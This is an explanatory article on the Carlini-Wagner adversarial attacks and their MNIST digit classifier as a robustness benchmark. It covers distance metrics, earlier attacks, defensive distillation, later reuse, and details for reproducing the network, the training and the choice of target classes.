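# The Carlini and Wagner attacks on MNIST as a benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers

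## Adversarial examples and the ways to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. With images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers have since described an image classifier's robustness by the size of the change needed to fool it. To find that size, they run attacks, algorithms that search for such a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three widely used attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and tried them on several networks, including a small classifier of handwritten digits. Later researchers reused the attacks and the digit classifier to test their own attacks and defences.

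### The digits and the classifier

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, offered it to people who wanted real data that needed little preprocessing. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, or 784 numbers, with a label from 0 to 9. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (blank) to 255 (ink). Carlini and Wagner divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1, as most attack papers do.

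LeCun and colleagues shrank black-and-white scans of digits to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred each digit in the larger grid. The shrinking produced grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore call the images essentially binary and think it fair to expect a classifier to cope when every pixel changes by as much as 0.25. That would be too much to expect of a classifier of photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, limited most of their experiments on photographs to changes of at most 16 out of 255 per pixel, or about 0.06, because people perceive these as slight noise at most.

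High-school students wrote the first 5,001 images in the MNIST test set, and 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing is much cleaner, wrote the other 4,999. Yadav and Bottou (2019) found this in *Cold Case* by tracing the digits back to their writers. The original MNIST page lists the cleaner half first. Experimenters who attack only the first thousand test images to save time are therefore working on the messier handwriting.

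A classifier for these images is a function that takes 784 numbers and returns ten. Its last layer before the output computes ten raw scores, the logits, which Carlini and Wagner write as $Z(x)$ for an image $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People read $F(x)_i$ as the probability that the image shows digit $i$, and the label $C(x)$ is the digit with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest logit always gets the largest probability, so the logits alone determine the label. They also preserve differences that almost disappear after softmax. With two classes, a logit lead of 10 gives the leading class a probability of about 0.99995, and doubling the lead to 20 raises that probability by less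 than 0.00005.

Most attacks use a gradient. The gradient of an output with respect to the pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel, giving the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass. Training uses the gradient of a loss (usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct label) to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their example is a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The gradient is large there and close to zero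 elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in the input will greatly change the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why small changes to many pixels are so effective. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. For 784 pixels and a shift of 0.1, that is about $78m$, the same as changing 78 pixels of average weight from blank to full ink. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because its effects on the sum cancel on average.

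### Targets and the attacker's knowledge

Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the changed image and $\delta = x' - x$ the perturbation. The pixel values of $x'$ must stay between 0 and 1 for it to be a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives $x'$ any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class $t$ beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier's label for $x'$, written $C(x')$, is $t$.

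A digit has nine possible target classes, and the closest of the nine targeted adversarial examples is also the closest untargeted one. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore never larger than the smallest one for a given target, and it is usually smaller. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to trying every target and keeping the closest result.

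Carlini and Wagner also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and can compute any gradient. The attacker does not need the training data. Papernot and colleagues also list weaker attackers, such as one who can only submit images and see the network's outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative and realistic, since an attacker with only query access can train a substitute network, attack it, and often use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. A simpler reason to assume full access when measuring robustness is that the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example does not depend on what the attacker knows.

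### Three distances

Closeness needs a definition, because with a large enough change a 3 really does become an 8 and the classifier is right to relabel it. Three distances are common:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of pixels with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max(|\delta_1|, \dots, |\delta_n|)$$

Take a perturbation that changes three pixels by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and leaves the other 781 as they were. Its L0 distance is 3. Its L2 distance is the square root of 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01, which is about 0.55. Its L-infinity distance is 0.5. Now compare a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.02:

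| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.02 each | 784 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Under L2, the speckled image and the uniformly shifted image are practically the same distance from the original. The speckled image is far closer under L0, and the shifted image is far closer under L-infinity. The size of a perturbation, called its distortion, is therefore useful only if the distance is named, and a classifier that holds up well under one distance may do badly under another. Carlini and Wagner do not choose between the three distances. They write that none of them matches human perception, and they built an attack for each because earlier work had used all three.

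Distortions must be on the same scale to be compared. L2 and L-infinity distances are 255 times larger when pixels range from 0 to 255 than when they range from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues reported their MNIST distortions as a root mean square over the 784 pixels. Multiplying those figures by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 distance.

### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Attackers can put two different questions to a classifier. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

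$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a wrong label}$$

A fixed-budget attack starts from a maximum distortion $\epsilon$ and looks for any success inside it, usually by making the loss as large as possible:

$$\text{maximise } \text{loss}(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts current attacks into two families, minimum-norm and fixed-budget. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are minimum-norm attacks, which return a distance for each image. These distances can be used to calculate the share of images misclassified at any $\epsilon$. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether each image is misclassified at one $\epsilon$. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on MNIST and raised the error rate of a maxout network, a type of neural network,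 to 89.4%. That figure doesn't show whether most of those images would have been misclassified at 0.05 or only at 0.24.

### The attacks before Carlini and Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues built a targeted minimum-norm attack for L2 distance, known as L-BFGS after the general-purpose optimiser it runs on. It minimises $c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(x', t)$ while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. It repeats this with different values of the constant $c$ to find the closest image that the classifier labels $t$.

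The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a fixed-budget attack for L-infinity distance that needs only one gradient. It moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss $J$ for the correct label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Kurakin and colleagues turned this into an iterated attack with many small steps of size $\alpha$. After each step it clips the image, which means that it pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and into the valid range:

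$$x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_k, y))\}, \quad x'_0 = x$$

(Anyone writing code should start from this version. Carlini and Wagner's summary of the attack begins at zero and clips the step instead of the image.)

JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues, is a targeted attack designed to keep L0 distance small. At each step it uses gradients to pick the pair of pixels that would most raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, then changes both. It stops when the label changes to the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a set limit.

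DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted minimum-norm attack, mainly for L2 distance. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, which allows it to calculate the shortest step to the nearest class boundary with an exact formula. It takes that step and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes.

### Upper and lower bounds

Each image has a smallest distortion, of size $d^*$, that makes the classifier err. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance $d$ gives only an upper bound, $d^* \leq d$, because the search may have missed a closer one. A lower bound, $d^* \geq r$, requires a proof that no image within distance $r$ gets a wrong label. If an attack succeeds at 1.4 and a proof covers everything up to 0.9, then $d^*$ lies between 0.9 and 1.4.

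The upper bound can be very loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same MNIST network, a version of the early convolutional network LeNet, and reported the average L2 distortion as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. The averages were 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. Someone who had run only the fast gradient sign method would have judged the network five times as robust as DeepFool showed it to be. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, which its designers built for speed and for L-infinity distance. The choice of attack also distorts comparisons between networks. On a second MNIST network, with only fully connected layers, the averages were 0.11, 0.12 and 0.39. LeNet was more robust under all three attacks, but by a factor of 1.8 according to DeepFool and 2.6 according to the fast gradient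 sign method.

Robustness is harder to prove. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that all attempts so far had relied on approximations. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification, a family of methods for proving properties of software and hardware, to construct adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones exist. They showed that one defence, retraining a network on adversarial examples, increased the distortion needed to fool it by a factor of 4.2. A weak attack cannot have inflated that factor, because the examples are proven to be the closest possible.

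An attack that finds no adversarial example provides no bound on robustness, because the failure looks the same whether no such example is within reach or the search was too poor to find it. Kurakin and colleagues state that none of the methods they describe guarantees a misclassification. This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on adversarial examples, its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network classified the other 82.1% of images correctly after a single step along the gradient, but the experiment did not show whether it would do so under a longer search.

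Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner used a longer search against networks with this defence and found an adversarial example for every image they tried.

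## How the attacks and the MNIST classifier became a reference

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, and they took their digit classifier from the paper that proposed this defence, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015). Within nine months, Carlini and Wagner had written two papers against the defence, and the second contained the three attacks.

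### From defensive distillation to the three attacks

To distil a network, Papernot and colleagues train it in the usual way, except that they divide its logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. They then use its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. They set the temperature back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

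They tested the result with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 MNIST test images and tried to turn each one into every other digit, stopping an attempt once it had changed 112 of the 784 pixels. Without distillation, 95.89% of the 900 attempts succeeded. With distillation at a temperature of 100, only 0.45% did. Later authors round these figures to 95% and 0.5%. The defence reduced accuracy on unaltered test digits only slightly, from 99.51% for the original network to 99.05% for one distilled at a temperature of 20. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%.

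Carlini and Wagner (2016) replied in July with a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They trained the same nine-layer network on MNIST, distilled it at a temperature of 100, and repaired JSMA. Distillation had inflated the logits, which distorted the attack's ranking of pixels, so they divided the logits by the temperature before computing gradients. They also simplified the ranking formula and let the attack pick single pixels instead of pairs. The repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.6% of the image's 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner give 4.7% because they counted 768 pixels.

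Carlini and Wagner ran the same repaired attack on a network without distillation, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. The experiment gave no sign that distillation protected the network, but it did not show that distillation weakened it. They advised anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack failed, since a small modification might make it work again.

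The full paper, with the three new attacks, followed in August 2016. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success for all three, with or without distillation, but they counted an attempt as a success however much the image had changed, so the figure means little without the size of the changes. On the distilled MNIST network, the L0 attack changed 19 pixels on average for a random target class and 36 for the hardest one. Both averages are far below the limit of 112 pixels in the original test of distillation, which had suggested that attacks would almost never succeed. Distillation raised the average L2 distortion for a random target by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.2, and the average L-infinity distortion from 0.16 to 0.18.

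### Why other researchers adopted the pair

The new attacks also did well on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best earlier ones they knew of for each distance metric. The table shows the average distortion when the attacker can pick the easiest of the nine wrong classes for each image.

| Distance | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, best earlier attack | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, best earlier attack |
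|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8.5 | 17 (JSMA) | 5.9 | 20 (JSMA) |
| L2 | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.14 (iterated gradient sign) | 0.0092 | 0.0078 (iterated gradient sign) |

The improvement is large under L0 and L2. Under L-infinity it is slight on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the older attack of Kurakin and colleagues found closer adversarial examples. That one result contradicts the abstract, where Carlini and Wagner call their attacks "never worse" than earlier ones. With harder target classes, their L-infinity attack did better on CIFAR-10 too. They also tested the attacks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where the L0 attack was the first published attack to reach chosen target classes.

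This comparison favoured the new attacks because Carlini and Wagner ran it themselves, using their own versions of DeepFool and the gradient sign attacks, and because their L2 and L-infinity attacks typically ran for 10 to 100 times as long as the earlier ones. People who wanted the smallest distortion and could wait had good reason to switch, but those who needed adversarial examples at every step of training did not.

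Carlini and Wagner also made reuse easy by posting the code for all three attacks, for training the networks and for reproducing their results. They wrote, "We hope our attacks will be used as a benchmark", and the attacks later were. They recommended that designers of a new defence try the attacks on it before trusting it. They advised designers to make sure first that the defence stops the L2 attack, because a defence that does so will also stop the other two. This is easiest to see for the L0 attack, which runs the L2 attack repeatedly. Their advice may help explain why later authors mostly used only the L2 attack.

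The MNIST classifier was attractive because its small network and small images made both training and attacks quick. Many defences change how a network learns, so each setting tested requires training a new network. Papernot and colleagues, for example, distilled networks at nine temperatures. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports run times for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. With a generous number of steps, attacking 1,000 MNIST images took about 14 minutes on one graphics card, while the same number of ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours.

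MNIST also seemed hard to attack. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) called it the most difficult of its three datasets, judged by the average distortion per pixel. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack needed an average distortion of 1.97 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, although a CIFAR-10 image has almost four times as many values to change. This makes MNIST the easiest of the three to defend, so a defence that fails there has little to recommend it, while success there is weaker evidence of robustness.

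### A classifier chosen for comparability

Papernot and colleagues wanted familiar convolutional networks with accuracy close to the best of the time, and they built one for MNIST and a larger one for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner copied both so that readers could compare their results directly with those for distillation. Neither group chose the MNIST classifier for being a particularly good test of robustness.

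Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network classified 80% of test images correctly, when the best networks managed 95%. It also overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images. Carlini and Wagner knew the standard remedies, such as training on altered copies of the images, but left them out because Papernot and colleagues had not used them. The MNIST network was less of a compromise, since its accuracy of 99.5% was comparable to the best available. The two groups' training settings do not match completely, however. Carlini and Wagner call theirs identical but list a momentum of 0.9 for MNIST, where Papernot and colleagues list 0.5.

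Later researchers who adopted the MNIST network could compare their results with earlier ones. But the choice of network had suited a dispute about a single defence, and they had no assurance that a ranking of attacks or defences on it would hold on another network.

### What later papers took over

Six papers from 2017 to 2019 illustrate how researchers reused the attacks and the MNIST classifier. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked networks without access to their gradients. They estimated the gradients by changing pixels slightly and observing the output probabilities. *EAD* extended the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with a penalty on the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that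 the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original.

The other three served different purposes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that uses gradients sampled around an image to estimate a lower bound on the distortion needed to change its classification. Rony and colleagues developed DDN, an L2 attack that needs far fewer steps than the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and for altered copies of it.

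| Method and source | MNIST network | Use of the Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* | "Same DNN model", with a reference to Carlini and Wagner's list of layers | Comparison, and a modified form of its objective |
| EAD, by Chen and colleagues | Newly trained, following the models Carlini and Wagner provided | Comparison at default settings, and the same scoring by easiest, random and hardest target |
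| Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues | "Same" network, with a reference to one version of the released code | Comparison, with the original code at default settings |
| CLEVER, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | Same structure, plus versions with two defences | Upper bound to set beside the score |
| DDN, by Rony and colleagues | Same architecture and training settings, own trained network | Comparison, after a rewrite for different software |
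| TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* | Same architecture, own robust training | One of several tests of the defence |

All six papers use the same architecture, but there is little evidence that they use the same weights. Rony and colleagues say that they used the same architecture "for a fair comparison" and report 99.44% accuracy for the network they trained. Chen and colleagues also trained their own, and TRADES requires a different training method. In *ZOO* and the Boundary Attack paper, "same" could in principle include the weights. However, Carlini and Wagner describe their release as containing code to train the networks, so anyone who followed it would normally get new weights.

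The name "Carlini-Wagner network" refers to a design that many people have trained separately, so the weights can differ between papers. This may explain part of the spread in published distortions, and different test images and attack settings may explain the rest. Averaged over target classes, the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack needed a distortion of 1.76 in the original paper, 1.95 in the experiments of Rony and colleagues, 1.97 in those of Chen and colleagues and 2.01 in *ZOO*.

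Papers also describe this design in different ways. Papernot and colleagues count nine layers because they include two pooling layers, which only shrink the image. The CLEVER experiments leave those out and call it a "7-layer" network. TRADES describes it as four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The TRADES experiments also use a smaller MNIST network, with two convolutional layers, to measure the effect of a training parameter, and results for that network do not belong in a comparison with the others.

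Some of these experiments were unusually clear because they shared a network and an attack. *ZOO* keeps most of the Carlini-Wagner objective but estimates the gradients, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of that estimation. In untargeted attacks, using estimated gradients instead of real ones raised the average L2 distortion only from 1.48 to 1.50, but increased the time per attack from 0.48 to 1.38 minutes. *EAD* adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and setting the penalty's weight to zero recovers the original. With a small penalty, the average L1 distortion fell from 22.5 to 17.4, while the L2 distortion rose only from 1.97 to 2.00.

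The CLEVER results list an average L-infinity distortion of 0.455 for untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on the MNIST network, although Carlini and Wagner's own L-infinity attack had needed only 0.13 for the easiest target. The experimenters probably ran the L2 attack and measured its results under L-infinity. An attack that minimises L2 distortion does not necessarily keep L-infinity distortion small, so the 0.455 figure is a poor measure of robustness under L-infinity.

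The Carlini-Wagner test of TRADES on MNIST is even less informative. The attack lowered accuracy from 99.48% to 99.46%, a difference of two images in 10,000. The results list the permitted L2 distance as 0.005. Taken literally, that allows little more than changing one pixel by one grey level, so almost any network would pass.

Counting six papers also overstates how many groups adopted the benchmark independently. The same five people wrote *ZOO* and *EAD*, and the code for CLEVER is in the GitHub account of one of them, Huan Zhang. The Boundary Attack, DDN and TRADES came from other groups, so their use of the same architecture is better evidence that it had become a common reference.

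### The benchmark's standing in 2026

The TRADES results already showed signs that MNIST was losing its usefulness. Under the same 40-step attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the TRADES network classified 96.07% of MNIST images correctly, and an earlier network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples classified 96.01% correctly. The difference is six images in 10,000, so the two defences looked equally good on MNIST. TRADES was clearly better on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figures were 56.61% and 47.04% under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.031.

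Carlini and Wagner had written that their attacks did even better as the task became more complex, but Brendel and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack led on MNIST and fell behind on photographs. They ran untargeted attacks using the released code at its default settings. On MNIST, the median L2 distortion, converted from their score, was about 1.3 for Carlini-Wagner, 1.7 for the Boundary Attack and 1.8 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 and all three ImageNet networks, both DeepFool and the Boundary Attack found closer adversarial examples than Carlini-Wagner did. These results show that the attack's ranking on MNIST cannot be assumed to hold on other datasets, though they do not prove that the attack was weaker in principle, because the default settings may have suited the digits better than the photographs.

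Rony and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they allowed the Carlini-Wagner attack many more steps. On MNIST, it produced the smallest average distortion of any attack they tested, 1.396, but needed about 54,000 gradient computations. Their own attack, DDN, came within 5% of that distortion with 100 computations. On ImageNet, DDN reached an average distortion of 0.37 with 300 computations, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reached 0.47 with more than 21,000.

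Current benchmarks for attacks, including AttackBench, use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers*, a 2026 study, leaves the Carlini-Wagner attack out of its pool of minimum-norm attacks. Researchers with a new attack still run Carlini-Wagner as a baseline, which lets readers compare the new attack with ten years of earlier results. However, beating Carlini-Wagner no longer shows that an attack is among the best available.

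## Setting up the classifier, the images and the target classes

To compare a new attack with these older results, a researcher needs the same kind of classifier, the same test images and the same rule for choosing target classes. Carlini and Wagner describe all three in their paper. The released code includes some details that the paper omits, and it differs from the paper in a few places.

### The network

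The reference classifier, which Carlini and Wagner took from the work on defensive distillation, begins with convolutional layers. Each layer slides 3 by 3 filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum at every position to produce a grid of numbers called a channel. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling halves the width and height of every channel by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square. The network ends with fully connected layers, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer.

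| Layer | Size of output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters, ReLU | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 |
| Convolution, 32 filters, ReLU | 24 × 24 × 32 | 9,248 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 12 × 12 × 32 | 0 |
| Convolution, 64 filters, ReLU | 10 × 10 × 64 | 18,496 |
| Convolution, 64 filters, ReLU | 8 × 8 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Max pooling, 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 × 64 | 0 |
| Fully connected, 200 units, ReLU | 200 | 205,000 |
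| Fully connected, 200 units, ReLU | 200 | 40,200 |
| Fully connected, 10 units | 10 logits | 2,010 |
| Total | | 312,202 |

The parameters are the weights and biases that training adjusts. Each filter in the third convolutional layer covers a 3 by 3 square in all 32 incoming channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights, plus one bias. With 64 such filters, the layer has 64 × 289 = 18,496 parameters. Each of the 200 units in the first fully connected layer has 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 weights, plus one bias, which gives the layer 200 × 1,025 = 205,000 parameters, about two thirds of the network's total.

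These totals depend on whether the convolutions pad the edges of the image, which the paper does not specify. The code in Carlini (2016), *setup_mnist.py*, uses no padding. A 3 by 3 filter fits into 26 positions across a row of 28 pixels, so every convolution trims two rows and two columns. Padding with zeros to keep the grid at full size gives 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 values before the first fully connected layer. The padded network has 734,602 parameters, more than twice as many as the unpadded version, and still matches the published list of layers. Comparing parameter counts is therefore a quick way to catch a mismatch between two versions.

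Carlini and Wagner's table of layers ends in a softmax, but the network in the code stops at the logits. According to the instructions in Carlini (2016), *nn_robust_attacks*, any other model should also output logits, because the attacks work on them.

### Training

Carlini and Wagner trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. They list these settings:

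- learning rate 0.1, which scales the size of each adjustment
- momentum 0.9, the share of the previous adjustment that carries over into the next
- dropout 0.5, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step
- batches of 128 images
- 50 epochs, or passes through the training images

The learning rate is uncertain. In their short July 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner said they used a slightly smaller rate than the 0.1 used in the distillation work, because training converged faster. A copy of the training script *train_models.py* (Carlini, 2016) sets the rate to 0.01, but another group modified that copy for a defence called MagNet and may have changed the rate.

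The effective learning rate also depends on momentum. If the gradient stays constant, momentum $m$ eventually makes each update $1/(1-m)$ times as large as it would be without momentum. The distillation work used a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.5, for an effective rate of 0.2. Carlini and Wagner's published settings give an effective rate of 1.0, and the script's give 0.1, so the script is closer to the distillation settings than the published table is. Anyone whose training fails to converge at a learning rate of 0.1 has good reason to try 0.01.

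The code differs from a plain reading of the paper in two smaller ways. It sets aside the first 5,000 training images to monitor accuracy, leaving 55,000 for training. The modified script also applies dropout only after the first of the two 200-unit layers; the paper gives a dropout rate but doesn't specify where dropout applies.

Accuracy on the 10,000 test images shows whether training worked. Carlini and Wagner reached 99.5% in the full paper and 99.4% in the July one, and Rony and colleagues reached 99.44% with their own copy. These results differ by at most about ten images, which could be due to chance. A copy at 98% would make about 200 errors instead of 50, a sign that something had gone wrong. But matching accuracy does not guarantee matching robustness, because accuracy depends only on the labels the classifier gives the test images, not on how close those images are to being misclassified.

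### The test images and their pixel values

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images. Each image has nine target classes, which makes 9,000 attacks instead of the 90,000 needed for the full test set. Because the block of images is fixed, other researchers can also use the same images, as Rony and colleagues did. Two attacks can then be compared image by image, so that an unusually easy or hard digit affects both.

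These images all come from the first half of the test set, which was written by a different group of people than the second half, so an average over them may not match the average over all 10,000. The sample size also limits precision. If an attack succeeds on about half of the 1,000 images within a given distance, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 3 percentage points.

Not every MNIST figure in Carlini and Wagner's paper comes from this block. They compared candidate versions of the L2 attack on 1,000 random images, and the version closest to their final attack had average distortions of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class. The corresponding main results are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The different images can hardly explain so large a gap. The larger numbers are roughly the squares of the smaller ones, so they may be squared distances. The main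 results are the ones to compare against.

The paper describes pixels scaled to the range from 0 to 1, but the released code then subtracts 0.5, so that they run from -0.5 to 0.5. This does not affect the distance between two images, because the same number is subtracted from both. However, a classifier trained on the shifted images will misread images scaled from 0 to 1, because blank paper then has the value 0, which represented mid-grey in training.

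The attack has to use the same range. The code in *l0 attack* builds every candidate image from a function whose values lie between -0.5 and 0.5. With a classifier that expects 0 to 1, it could never make a pixel brighter than mid-grey, and it could produce invalid negative values. Ecosyste.ms' *carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests* lists an open complaint that the L0 and L-infinity attacks have no setting for the range. The simplest solution is to keep the shifted range throughout.

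Some data pipelines also divide pixels by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. L2 and L-infinity distances measured on those values are about 3.2 times too large and need converting back before any comparison.

### Three ways to choose the target class

Carlini and Wagner summarised their targeted attacks in three ways. In the best case, they attacked every wrong class and kept the one that needed the least distortion. In the worst case, they kept the one that needed the most. In the average case, they picked one wrong class at random.

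Suppose that turning a certain 7 into each of the nine other digits takes L2 distortions of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.8. The best case is 1.2 and the worst case is 2.8. The average case could be any of the nine, with an expected value of 1.86. Repeating this for all 1,000 images and averaging gives the figures in the paper:

| Distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
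| L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The choice of case can matter more than the choice of attack. The same network appears 29% more robust under L2 in the average case than in the best case, and its L0 distortion is almost four times as high in the worst case as in the best. The best-case figure is the right one to compare with an untargeted attack, while the worst case describes an attacker who needs one particular label that happens to be the hardest to produce.

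Later authors use similar names for different procedures. Rony and colleagues' "average case" is the mean over all nine targets, which has the same expected value as a random target but less noise. They label the worst case "least likely", although they select it by the distortion needed. Weng, Zhang and Carlini (2018), whose code is adapted from Carlini's, use "least" in *utils.py* for the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability before any attack, which need not be the hardest to reach. Their random target excludes the least likely class and the runner-up, so it comes from seven classes instead of nine.

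The sample code in Carlini (2016), *test_attack.py*, follows the paper's rule for MNIST. It takes consecutive test images and pairs each one with all nine classes other than its true label. As released, it attacks only the first image and prints nine distortions. To reproduce the paper's figures, users have to raise the number of images to 1,000 and compute the three cases themselves.

### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

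Carlini and Wagner exclude the true label from the possible targets, but not the label the classifier currently gives. If the classifier misclassifies a 4 as a 9, then 9 is one of the nine targets, and the attack reaches it without changing a pixel, so the best-case distortion for that image is zero.

They point out that a classifier with 80% accuracy will need no change in 20% of best-case attacks. Suppose such a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and that those 800 need an average distortion of 1.5. Including the other 200 at zero lowers the mean to

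$$\frac{800 \times 1.5 + 200 \times 0}{1000} = 1.2$$

A classifier with 99.5% accuracy and the same average distortion of 1.5 on its correctly classified images would have a mean of 1.49 over all images. It would seem about a quarter more robust, although attackers would have to change the correctly classified images by the same average amount in both cases. The 200 zeros also lower the median of all 1,000 images, from about the 400th smallest distortion among the 800 correctly classified images to about the 300th.

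The average case is affected much less. A random target matches the classifier's wrong label only one time in nine, so about 22 of the 1,000 attacks would need no change. The worst case never selects the zero, because the classifier gives each image only one label and every other target therefore needs some change.

On MNIST the problem is negligible. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of 1,000 images would count as a distance of zero, and leaving them out would raise the best-case L2 mean from 1.36 to about 1.37. The effect could be larger on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's network was 80% accurate and they describe no filtering. If about 200 of 1,000 images counted as zero in their best-case L2 mean of 0.17, the mean for correctly classified images was about 0.21. For ImageNet they used only images that the network classified correctly, to avoid this effect.

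Both conventions are defensible. An average that counts errors as zero describes the whole classifier, while one that leaves them out describes only how hard its correct answers are to overturn. A paper that leaves errors out should also report the accuracy on unaltered images, because otherwise a defence that makes many errors could appear robust.

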